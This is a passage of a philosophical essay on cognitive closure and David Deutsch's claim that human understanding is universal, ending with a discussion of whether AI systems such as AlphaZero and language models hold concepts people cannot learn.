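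Defenders of closure usually have in mind a single person thinking without help, but Boudry and colleagues object that scientists use tools and work together. Instruments detect ultraviolet light, which we can't see, and show us the results. Writing lets people store far more than they can remember, and computers run climate models that nobody could work through alone. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists understand it together.

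People can also combine these aids, for example by building one metaphor on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. People had once found it hard to accept that planets circle the sun, and Newton explained their orbits by imagining a cannonball shot from a mountaintop. Boudry and colleagues argue that the possible combinations have no known limit.

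Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and so could never understand curved space-time. Human biology has not changed much since then, yet physicists understand curved space-time today. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach a limit, it will slow down gradually, as each step takes more effort than the last. This would be a practical limit rather than a fixed boundary on what humans can understand.

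A defender of closure can reply that an instrument for ultraviolet light works by turning it into something we can already see, and that an aid to thought must similarly end in something a person can think. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife. The man can then pick out red things, but Vlerick doesn't believe he has acquired a new concept. If there is a concept we can't acquire, aids might similarly let us identify the cases it applies to without giving us the concept.

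Vlerick thinks that aids can do more than this, because they change how people reason. He says that Kant believed humans could conceive of space and time only as absolute, and that Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what people will never conceive. It shows that Kant put the limit in the wrong place, but there may still be a limit somewhere else. McGinn once compared closure to our inability to fly, and Vlerick answered that we fly in aeroplanes. But a passenger reaches her destination without being able to fly, and someone who reads an answer off a computer may similarly get it without understanding it.

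Being able to combine concepts endlessly also doesn't mean that people can form every concept, as the herder with only PAIR illustrates. Boudry and colleagues would have to show that the combinations eventually include every concept a true theory needs, and they don't claim to have shown this.

Sharing the work among many people also has a limit. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson could divide the task because each part had someone who understood it. A primitive concept can't be divided this way. If no individual can grasp it, it isn't clear how a group could, although a group might still be able to use a theory that contains it.

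### Where the burden of proof lies

Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the defenders of closure. For every supposed mystery, the defenders should show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring us closer to a solution. This standard is very demanding but fair for McGinn, who names a particular problem and says that people can never solve it. He can't meet it by pointing out that they have failed so far, which he himself calls "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

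They also think that McGinn's position undermines itself, because he would need to know a good deal about consciousness, which he says is a mystery, to know that our minds are unsuited to explaining it. Dennett adds that anyone who states a question clearly enough to call it unanswerable has given people something to investigate. These objections are not decisive. A man born blind can know that he will never see red, even though he doesn't know what red looks like. But he knows this partly because sighted people have told him about colours, and nobody can tell us about P.

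Fodor and Chomsky have less to prove, because they claim only that some truths are closed to human minds. An explanation of consciousness would not refute that claim. The claim is also nearly impossible to test, because they can't say which truths they mean.

The same standard applies to the claim that people have or can acquire the concepts needed to understand every true theory, including those nobody has thought of. McGinn points out that human minds must work according to some principles, and that it takes an argument to show that these principles are enough to solve every problem we can formulate. His critics mostly agree. Vlerick accepts that some aspects of the world might turn out to be beyond us, and Boudry and colleagues call it "epistemic hubris" to assume that people will eventually understand everything. So even if every argument for closure fails, anyone who believes that human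 inventions leave no gaps still needs a positive reason to think that our minds differ in this respect from those of monkeys and of Nagel's imaginary people.

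## The argument that human understanding is universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He thinks the ability to create explanations resembles the ability to compute. A machine that reaches a certain threshold can compute whatever any other machine can. Deutsch thinks human minds have reached a similar threshold and are therefore universal, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time, memory and aids.

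### One machine that can do the work of any other

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that moves along a tape, one square at a time, and follows a table of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine does when it is in a certain state and reads a certain symbol. Suppose the tape has one mark for each animal in a herd. A machine with two states, A and B, starts in A, switches state at every mark, and writes down its state when it reaches a blank square. For a herd of 47 it writes B, as it does for every odd number.

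This machine can do nothing else, but Turing showed that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. We write the first machine's table of rules on its tape, followed by the marks. The universal machine looks up the rule for the first machine's current state and symbol, carries it out, notes the new state, and goes back to the table for the next rule. It takes many more steps than the first machine but gets the same answer.

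Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited. Deutsch's example is the chip in a washing machine, which could do astrophysics if it had the right program, enough memory and a way to take in data. A universal machine can't answer every question. For instance, neither it nor any other machine can carry out the procedure that Hilbert wanted for his tenth problem, because no such procedure exists.

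Deutsch argues that no brain, human or alien, can compute anything that a universal computer can't. A brain is a physical object, and in his view the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object as accurately as we like. A person can also do what Turing's machine does, since she can look up rules and write down symbols. With unlimited paper and time, she could run the program of any mind.

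### Deutsch's dilemma

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that there are two ways to take this:

1. Our brains might be too slow or have too little memory. Then computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper did before them.
2. We might be unable to understand them for some other reason, which no tool could remedy. Then Rees is just claiming that the world can't be explained. We might as well go back to myths such as that of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter.

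The first half of the dilemma deals with practical limits and the second with expressive and acquisition limits.

The second half of the argument is much less convincing than the first. Deutsch thinks a realm that only superhumans could explain is as arbitrary as a myth, because we could make up any story about it and no story would be better than another. That would be a good objection to someone who used such a realm to explain why winter comes. But Rees was making a guess about brains, which doesn't require a story about what the missing theories contain. Nor did he suggest that parts of the world have no explanation; quantum theory explains a great deal, although no chimpanzee will ever understand it.

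We could also have evidence that a theory is beyond human understanding. If visitors correctly predicted every earthquake for a century, and tried throughout that time to teach us their method without success, we might still be wrong to conclude that we couldn't understand it. But we would have better grounds for that conclusion than anyone has for believing in Persephone.

Deutsch adds that anything beyond our understanding would affect the things we think we understand, so our explanations of those things would fail too. But explanations can be good without being complete. Black explained why ice takes so long to melt without knowing what heat was.

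In an online discussion of the dilemma, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch's defender alanf puts the challenge more fairly. If memory and speed don't limit our understanding, he says, any limit must come from some other factor, and he asks what that could be. A believer in cognitive closure can answer that we may lack a process for forming some primitive concept. This is a possible factor, but nobody has shown that human minds have this defect.

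### What evolution built the brain for

The biologist Richard Dawkins gives a reason to expect a limit on human understanding. Our eyes can't distinguish the colours of most stars because our ancestors didn't need to, and he sees no reason to expect our brains to be different. John Horgan similarly argues in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* that we evolved by natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

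Deutsch answers that an ability can work far outside the conditions in which it evolved. A bird that strays to a new island can still fly there, because its wings work by laws of aerodynamics that hold on both islands. If the same bird were carried several kilometres upwards, its wings would stop working because the air is too thin. So how far an ability extends depends on what makes it work. According to Deutsch, only the laws of nature limit what people can do by creating explanations.

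He argues for this by claiming that, for any change people might want to make to the physical world, either a law of nature forbids it or people could bring it about with the right knowledge. If no law forbade a change but nobody could bring it about whatever they knew, their inability would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, so a law of nature would forbid the change after all.

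If the argument is sound, it applies to learning a concept, which presumably involves a physical change in the brain. If no law of nature forbids the change, someone with the right knowledge could bring it about. But it doesn't follow that people can get that knowledge. The herders could perhaps learn NUMBER from the traders, who already have it. If there were no traders, and inventing a way to teach NUMBER required having the concept, the herders would never learn it, even though no law of nature forbids them from learning it.

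Deutsch also counts changes to our bodies among the things people can do. If progress ever depended on having two thumbs on each hand, he says, we could build gloves with two thumbs or alter ourselves to grow another. The same would apply to brains. Including such changes makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it also makes it a claim about what humans could become. One participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* grants that he could understand anything if someone slowly added better hardware to his brain, but doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him as he is now. McGinn could agree with all of this, since he thinks a mind is closed only relative to the way it forms concepts, and a rebuilt brain might form them differently.

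### Numerals and alphabets

Deutsch's positive case relies on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small improvement to a system removes a limit completely. The highest symbol in the old Roman numerals stood for a thousand, so people wrote larger numbers by repeating it, which amounts to tallying thousands. The Indian system we use today has only ten digits, but it can represent every whole number because a digit's value depends on its position. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump, from explaining nothing to being able to explain everything.

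He says something similar about alphabets. A writing system with one picture for each word needs a new picture whenever somebody coins a word, but an alphabet can already spell words that nobody has coined yet. This point is only about spelling, and it doesn't show that people can always supply the concepts they lack. A printer in 1500 could have set the word "entropy" in type without being any closer to the concept.

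Similarly, the digits can represent every whole number, but not a half or √−1 until somebody adds a new sign or rule. A system can therefore be universal for one purpose and still be unable to represent other things. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch wrote that understanding depends on "having the right concepts, explanations and theories" rather than on knowing many facts. To show that people can always get the right concepts, he would need something that guarantees it, as the rule about position guarantees that the digits can represent every whole number.

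One of his own examples suggests why past success can't settle the question. Archimedes invented a system of numerals that ran up to 10^800,000,000, and then extended it to a far higher limit, but he never made it unlimited. Merchants who used either version would never have met a number they couldn't write, and might well have concluded that the system was universal.

### Running a program without grasping it

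A person who could run any program on paper might still not understand what the program was about. Suppose the traders give a herder rules for combining their marks. He can now work out which mark to write when two herds merge. But if the rules are all he has, he can't tell why the answer is the same whichever herd comes first, and he won't notice if one of the rules is wrong.

Another participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* makes this objection with the Ackermann function, which is closely related to the function in Boolos's argument. He says he could probably compute its value for 5 and 5 with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. He adds that he can understand some things without computing them. Boolos's short proof, for example, lets us see that f(5, 5) has the property D, although nobody will ever write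 out f(5, 5).

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues that virtually anything can be a vehicle, so no description of atoms' positions could cover all possible vehicles, and that games are even harder to describe this way. If that is right, a computer could simulate a whole city down to the last atom without having the concept VEHICLE.

Deutsch agrees with much of this. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that we can't explain why Napoleon lost at Waterloo by saying that an atom went left rather than right several years earlier, even if that is true. We have to talk about strategy, guns and numbers of soldiers. alanf also points out that Deutsch does not equate being able to explain anything with being able to run any program.

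A better defence starts from Deutsch's view that minds are nothing but computation. If he is right, another mind's understanding of a theory is a program. A brain that ran this program as part of its own thinking would understand the theory too.

But someone who follows the program on paper isn't running it in that way. She is more like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who gives sensible answers in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Even if we say that the man and the instructions together understand Chinese, he still can't use the language on his own. We can't load a program into a brain as we load one into a computer. We have to learn, and the argument was supposed to establish that people can learn every concept.

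Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The pencil helped Einstein understand because he could read the results and go on reasoning with them. A computer that explains its answer can help us in the same way if we can follow the explanation.

### Who writes the program

A universal machine can run any program we give it, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. Deutsch accepts this difference. He told Pinker that a universal machine has almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is to create the knowledge from which to write its programs. So even if brains are universal computers, people may be unable to create some explanations that they could use if they had them.

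Deutsch's best reply is an example about nuclear power. In 1900, nobody wondering how to generate the electricity people would want in 2000 would have expected the answer to involve uranium. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity. A machine built to solve the problem, but unable to think of uranium, would never have invented nuclear power. It could have improved steam engines and batteries for a while, but eventually it would have "run up against a brick wall". Deutsch thinks any restriction on what a mind can think about would have the same effect, because nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will need. He mentions that winning the Second World War took both pure mathematics and skill at crosswords.

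Deutsch was arguing that a creative machine can't have a fixed limit on which ideas it can have. The uranium example supports him in one way, because it would be hard to build a machine that could investigate the world but not think of uranium. The machine might notice that certain rocks fog a photographic plate and start to study "whatever in these rocks does that". Its designers would have to block every indirect description of uranium, as the designers of Newspeak had to for political freedom. People who can describe an unknown thing by its effects can often investigate it and form a concept of it later.

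In another way the example favours believers in closure, because the machine would not know what it was missing. Its failures would look like ordinary ones, and it might spend centuries improving batteries. If evolution had left a similar gap in human minds, we would be in the same position. We might also be unable to get around the gap by describing the effects of what we were missing. People in 1900 didn't need a new kind of thought to conceive of uranium, a metal that chemists had known for over a century, but the herders may have no concepts from which to build NUMBER.

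### Limited time and memory

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but human brains have limited memory. One critic of Deutsch concludes that there is no jump to universality "because there is no jump to infinity". Human lifetimes are also limited. Someone who carried out one rule a second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second.

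Deutsch answers that a finite computer behaves exactly like a universal one as long as the task doesn't exceed its memory, and we can always make more memory. This is true of storage, but understanding often requires a person to see how several things fit together, which she can't do if she has to look them up one by one. Grouping them into chunks helps, as it helped the mind that can combine only five symbols. But if a theory had a thousand parts that all depended on one another and could not be grouped, we could write it down and check it line by line without anyone ever having the whole theory in mind at once.

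Time can be a harder limit than memory. Suppose the herders want to divide 47 animals between two boats so that both carry exactly the same weight. Each animal can go in either boat, so there are 2⁴⁷ arrangements, and a computer that checks a billion a second would take about 39 hours to check them all. With 100 animals it would take about 40 trillion years. A computer a billion times faster could handle only 30 more animals in the same time. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that avoids exponential growth in every case.

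The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that even when we know a computer could solve a problem in principle, how efficiently it could do so is more than a practical question. Pinker had a similar worry about universal machines. He granted that a universal machine could in theory hold a conversation, drive a car and change a baby, but doubted that knowing this helps much in building a machine that does these things. Some things that people could understand "given enough time" would take longer than the universe will last.

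This weakens the claim that people can understand everything more than it weakens the claim that they can understand whatever another mind can. If there is no shortcut, a much faster mind will also get stuck after about 30 more animals. But if the other mind has a concept that makes the search unnecessary, as Boolos's concept of a reachable number makes counting unnecessary, we would need to find that concept ourselves or learn it from the other mind. The invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that we could do either in a lifetime.

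### Differences between people

Many people never understand general relativity, even when a good teacher explains it to them. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what people could explain in theory with how well they actually think. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs in principle, but they aren't equally capable because they differ in speed and memory.

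Deutsch attributes the differences between people mostly to what they know and what they have chosen to think about. When Pinker said that genes account for some of the variation in nearly every measurable psychological trait, Deutsch replied that they may do so indirectly. He imagined a short boy who puts more thought into tennis because of his height and ends up better than his taller rivals. Pinker agreed that heritability concerns differences across a group and can't explain how one person came to have a particular idea. Heritability also doesn't show whether someone who finds relativity hard could learn it with another thirty years and a better teacher.

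That is a reasonable defence, but it makes universality very hard to test, because if a student gives up, Deutsch can say that she lacked interest or time. The differences also raise an awkward question about where the threshold is. Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine can explain why a friend is angry or why a boat has sunk. If they count as universal explainers, they could understand general relativity, and Nagel has described something impossible. If they don't, a mind can create some explanations and still be unable to create others, and our minds might be limited in the same way.

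Deutsch's argument depends on the first answer, that there are no partial explainers. He may be right. He says that the human abilities to explain, to be conscious and so on all seem to have arrived in one jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument that they come at different levels. But he grants that other levels are conceivable and calls his own view a tentative assumption, which is not enough to rule out Rees's suggestion.

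### Faster minds and better minds

If Deutsch is right, a mind can surpass ours only in speed, memory or knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence can do what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and it need not be faster at the tasks humans can do.

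Speed alone could make an enormous difference. Digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons, according to the summary. If a mind like Black's ran that much faster than a human brain, it could do ninety years of human thinking, the time between the Florentine academy's reports and Black's work, in less than five minutes. It would still have to wait ten and a half hours for the ice to melt, which would feel to it like about 12,000 years. Deutsch and Pinker agreed that no mind can speed up an experiment just by thinking faster.

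Quality is harder to define. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry based on Bostrom's book, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is close to circular. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. A chimpanzee whose brain ran ten million times faster would presumably still not discover quantum theory. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks chimpanzees don't create explanations at all.

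Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less than it seems. A task that humans can't do "in practice" may still be possible for them in principle. A mind with better concepts could find in 5 steps what takes us 20, which would make it a quality superintelligence even if we could express everything it thought. Bostrom also holds that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so all three have the same indirect reach. Deutsch could say the same about people, who might one day build a mind that understands whatever they can't. But they could build such a mind without understanding what it understands, just as parents can raise a physicist without learning any physics.

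To refute universality, someone would have to show that a mind could have a concept no human could grasp, even with unlimited time, memory and teaching. A problem that the other mind solves first, or a theory that humans find difficult, would not be enough.

Deutsch has to show that the jump from chimpanzees to humans was the last one. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram notes that cats have roughly 100 million neurons and no language that combines words, while humans have about 100 billion neurons and such a language. He asks what might become possible with 100 trillion. Deutsch has to explain why this second thousandfold increase would make no difference to what a mind can understand when the first made so much.

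Numerals show how this could happen. When a digit's value depends on its position, adding an eleventh digit makes some numbers shorter to write but doesn't let us write any whole number we couldn't write before. If concepts work like this, a mind with 100 trillion neurons could have much shorter theories than ours but none that we could never understand. If they work more like later number systems, where fractions and √−1 each needed something new, there may be more jumps to come.

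## Whether AI systems can hold concepts that people cannot

Nobody has met a mind with 100 trillion neurons, but people have built AI systems that beat them at chess, and researchers can look inside these systems for concepts. A machine concept is a distinction that an AI system represents internally and uses in its computation, whether or not people have a word for it. Someone who thinks machines have concepts beyond ours could be claiming any of three things:

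1. Some AI systems have concepts that nobody has yet.
2. People would find some of these concepts hard to learn.
3. People could never learn some of them.

Deutsch could accept that machines have concepts nobody has yet, because people may learn them later, as Black's students learned the difference between heat and temperature. Concepts that are hard to learn would impose a practical limit. Only a concept that people could never learn would refute universality, and there is much less evidence for concepts of that kind than for ones that are new to people or hard for them to learn.

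### Concepts in a chess program

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and its search procedure tries out continuations before the program chooses a move. Each layer of the network represents the position as a long list of numbers.

Researchers often represent a concept as another list of the same length. They multiply the two lists item by item and add up the results, and a high total means the concept is strongly present. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the concept was (1, 0, 1). A position represented as (2, 0, 5) would score 7, and one represented as (2, 6, 0) would score 2.

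Many of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar to human chess players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues accurately calculated many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although the network had never seen a human game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They had some reason to expect them. In 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The search for similar ideas in chess had four stages:

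1. The researchers went through AlphaZero's games for positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was good enough to score about 60 per cent against the weaker one, so it had presumably learned something late in its training.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a concept that scores higher all along the preferred continuation, or lower if the point of the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece.
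3. They checked whether they could teach the concept to an early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on less than a fifth of the positions that illustrate it. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept out of patterns from AlphaZero's games, and then out of patterns from grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent.

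At these rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive.

The last stage is meant to ensure that the concepts are new to people. Schut and colleagues support it by comparing the variety in AlphaZero's games with the variety in human games. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games in 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that human games don't. But people may have a concept that rarely shows up in their games. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky with little time left on the clock.

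### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, starting with about four puzzles for each. The correct answer to a puzzle was the move AlphaZero would play. The researchers then showed the grandmasters how AlphaZero would continue in the same positions, without naming or describing the concepts. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

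| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 puzzles to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this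 concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four after it.

The improvement may have had other causes. The later puzzles could have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random. The lesson might also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players this good already look for non-obvious ideas.

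As a control, the researchers trained some programs on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less than programs that studied positions chosen for a concept. But the article describes no control group of grandmasters who had a lesson on random positions or no lesson at all.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the figure could vary by chance) of only 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total rose by 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, not seven times. That is still some evidence of learning, but Schut and colleagues are right to call the study a proof of concept.

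Even if the grandmasters learned something new, they didn't need a new primitive concept. They already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, and AlphaZero combined these ideas in a way they found "not natural". Someone who knows the rules of chess and can reason about them faces no expressive limit on chess concepts, because there are only finitely many positions and the rules determine which moves lead to which results. We can define the best move in any position, though nobody could work it out for most positions. So people's existing stock of concepts was enough to express AlphaZero's, and they apparently faced only a practical limit in finding them.

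The study could hardly have found a concept that people can never learn. The researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another program, and they gave the grandmasters only a limited time to study the rest. Someone who fails to learn a concept from four examples might still learn it after seeing more.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had words for what AlphaZero was doing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin such words, because familiar ones may mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment, when it may have one that only partly overlaps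 with ours. Historians have the same problem if they translate the Florentines' word for heat as "temperature".

Hewitt and colleagues also describe how to give a language model a new word. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, so they add a list for the new word and adjust only that list until prompts containing the word get the right kind of response. They made a word for a certain length of response, which let them control how much the model wrote, and another for diversity, which made its responses more varied. With both words, they taught the model something that people already understand. They made a third word for what the model itself treats as a good response, so that people could use it to learn about one of the model's own concepts.

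In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to explain their new words. To test an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and checked whether it had the same effect. Some models offered synonyms that looked unrelated to a human reader but had a similar effect on the model. This suggests that models sometimes group words in ways that people don't, though an odd reaction to one word isn't necessarily a concept.

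A new word lets people refer to a machine concept, but they may still not grasp it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They would be like the herders who can recognise the traders' marks. Still, the word could be a first step, like the placeholders in Carey's account of bootstrapping. People could use it in hundreds of prompts, see what changes, and gradually form a concept to go with it. Hewitt and colleagues expect this to work best for concepts just beyond what people already understand, which they think is why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's ideas to champions.

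Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any machine concept with the words we already have, but they point out that the description could be extremely long. If English had no word for "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". These are good reasons to coin new words, but they show only a practical limit.

They also reply to people who expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve. Changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt, they point out, can drastically change a model's response, and nobody yet knows how to reason about why. They expect the gap between the two sets of concepts to widen as machines come to do things that people can't. They may be right, but a wider gap could just mean that people have more to learn.

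### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations, and argue as follows that there is plenty of room for them:

1. At any moment, a layer of a network is in some state, given by a list of numbers. If each number can take any value in some range, there are infinitely many possible states.
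2. A distinction separates the states that have some property from those that don't. Every set of states therefore corresponds to a possible distinction.
3. A description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols.
4. There are more sets of states than finite strings of symbols.
5. So some possible distinctions have no finite description.

The mathematician Georg Cantor showed that one infinite collection can be larger than another, so Step 4 can hold even though there are infinitely many descriptions and infinitely many sets of states. We can arrange all the descriptions in a single list, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and pair each with a different state. We then build a set of states by leaving out each paired state if its description applies to it and including it otherwise. No description picks out this set,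 because each is wrong about the state paired with it.

We described this set by talking about which descriptions apply to which states, and Cantor's argument shows that the language on the list can't express this about its own descriptions. If we add the missing concept, the larger language can describe the set, but the same argument then produces another set that it can't describe.

The argument is valid, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the distinctions that networks use. Most of the sets in the count are arbitrary, as if someone had tossed a coin for each state to decide whether to include it. Pierucci and colleagues agree that these sets are not representations. They count a distinction as represented only if a network reliably tracks it and uses it to compute something.

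Any distinction that meets this requirement has a finite description, because a real network is stored in a finite file that specifies the calculations it uses to make each distinction. So we can always describe a distinction as "the states for which this calculation gives more than 0.5" and then write out the calculation. It might involve billions of numbers, and perhaps nobody could reason with it. But that difficulty would come from the description's length or people's inability to grasp it, and would be unrelated to Cantor's theorem.

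The argument applies to machines as much as to people. Its only assumption about people is that they use finite descriptions, and computer programs do too. If some distinctions are beyond us for this reason, they are also beyond any AI system that has to write its theories down, and a limit that every mind shares doesn't count against universality.

Finally, a real network has finitely many states, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. A layer of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of these states, a number with 309 digits. But we can describe any of these sets with a row of 1,024 ones and zeros that marks whether each state is in the set. Few of the sets have a much shorter description, just as few strings have a short program. Pierucci and colleagues accept that real networks leave only a gap in complexity, which is a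 practical limit.

### The search for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether networks contain xeno-representations. They propose looking for something inside a model that researchers can find again in different contexts, and that changes the model's behaviour consistently when they alter it. Different methods of interpreting it should also give weak or conflicting answers about what it means.

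A hypothetical feature in an AI model responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. All of these overturn an expectation, but the model might group them by a more precise relation for which people have no concept.

This example and the others they give are hypothetical, and they do not report finding any xeno-representations. They attribute this partly to how researchers search. Most methods start with a concept people already have, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for it in the model. Even when researchers start from the model, they usually judge the results by whether people can label them. Such methods could indeed miss unfamiliar concepts. A simpler explanation is that language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so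 we would expect most of their concepts to be ours.

If researchers found something that met all the conditions, that would not show that people could never understand it. By the same tests, √−1 would have counted as a xeno-representation in 1600, yet students now learn about it at school. Pierucci and colleagues hope that people will eventually understand at least some of what they find. Their proposal is therefore mostly a way to look for concepts that people don't have yet.

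They also cite experiments with programs that learn to cooperate. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that such programs can develop signals that work almost perfectly but are hard for people to interpret. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela started with programs that communicated in a human language. When they rewarded the programs only for succeeding at a task, the language drifted away from normal usage. These experiments show that machines can develop codes that people find hard to read. But an unfamiliar code can express familiar concepts, as when a spy sends train times in cipher.

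### Whether current systems invent concepts

Cao and Yang argue that current AI systems can't invent concepts on their own, outside narrow settings such as DreamCoder's. In their view, language models get their concepts from their training data. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics and so lacks the concept of number. They ask whether the model would form the concept NUMBER by itself and keep it for later use, and answer that no current system does this.

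There is evidence that networks can take a small step in this direction. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs had units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots. But this resembles the rough sense of amount that babies and the herders have, and it would not help the network or the herders to state the law about merging herds.

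AlphaZero is a harder case for Cao and Yang. It learned only from its own games, so it can't have inherited its chess concepts from people's games. They still place it among the systems whose concepts are mostly fixed in advance. This makes sense only if inventing a concept takes more than forming a useful new distinction. People gave AlphaZero the board, the rules and the aim of winning, and it doesn't use its concepts outside chess.

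Cao and Yang use a ladder with four levels to set out what more they want from AI systems. A system at the bottom answers questions in a vocabulary that people gave it. At the next level, it also improves its answers by testing them repeatedly against a fixed standard. Above that, it can build reusable abstractions, but people still choose the field and decide what counts as success. At the top, it detects that its concepts are inadequate, invents new ones, reuses them in other fields, and revises its own standards for judging them. According to Cao and Yang, no system has clearly reached the top level.

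Few people would reach it alone either, since even complex numbers took many mathematicians centuries to develop. A fairer comparison might be between a whole scientific community and a large group of AI systems that share a memory.

Since Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026, AI systems have had striking successes in mathematics. Pierucci and colleagues report that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. About ten thousand AI agents worked on it and exchanged millions of messages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, called it "apparently settled" but has not finished evaluating the solution.

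This doesn't refute Cao and Yang. People stated the problem using concepts they already had, and OpenAI also provided a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Cao and Yang expect AI to do best in these conditions. To refute them, we would need to find that the systems had introduced a concept of their own that proved useful in other problems.

The Lean proof may well contain new definitions, but each must be built from concepts that people already have, using rules that people wrote. Anyone could in principle have written the same definitions, just as Cardano could have written Hamilton's rule for multiplying pairs. So such a proof can help people overcome a practical limit, but none of its concepts can be beyond an expressive limit for mathematicians who understand Lean.

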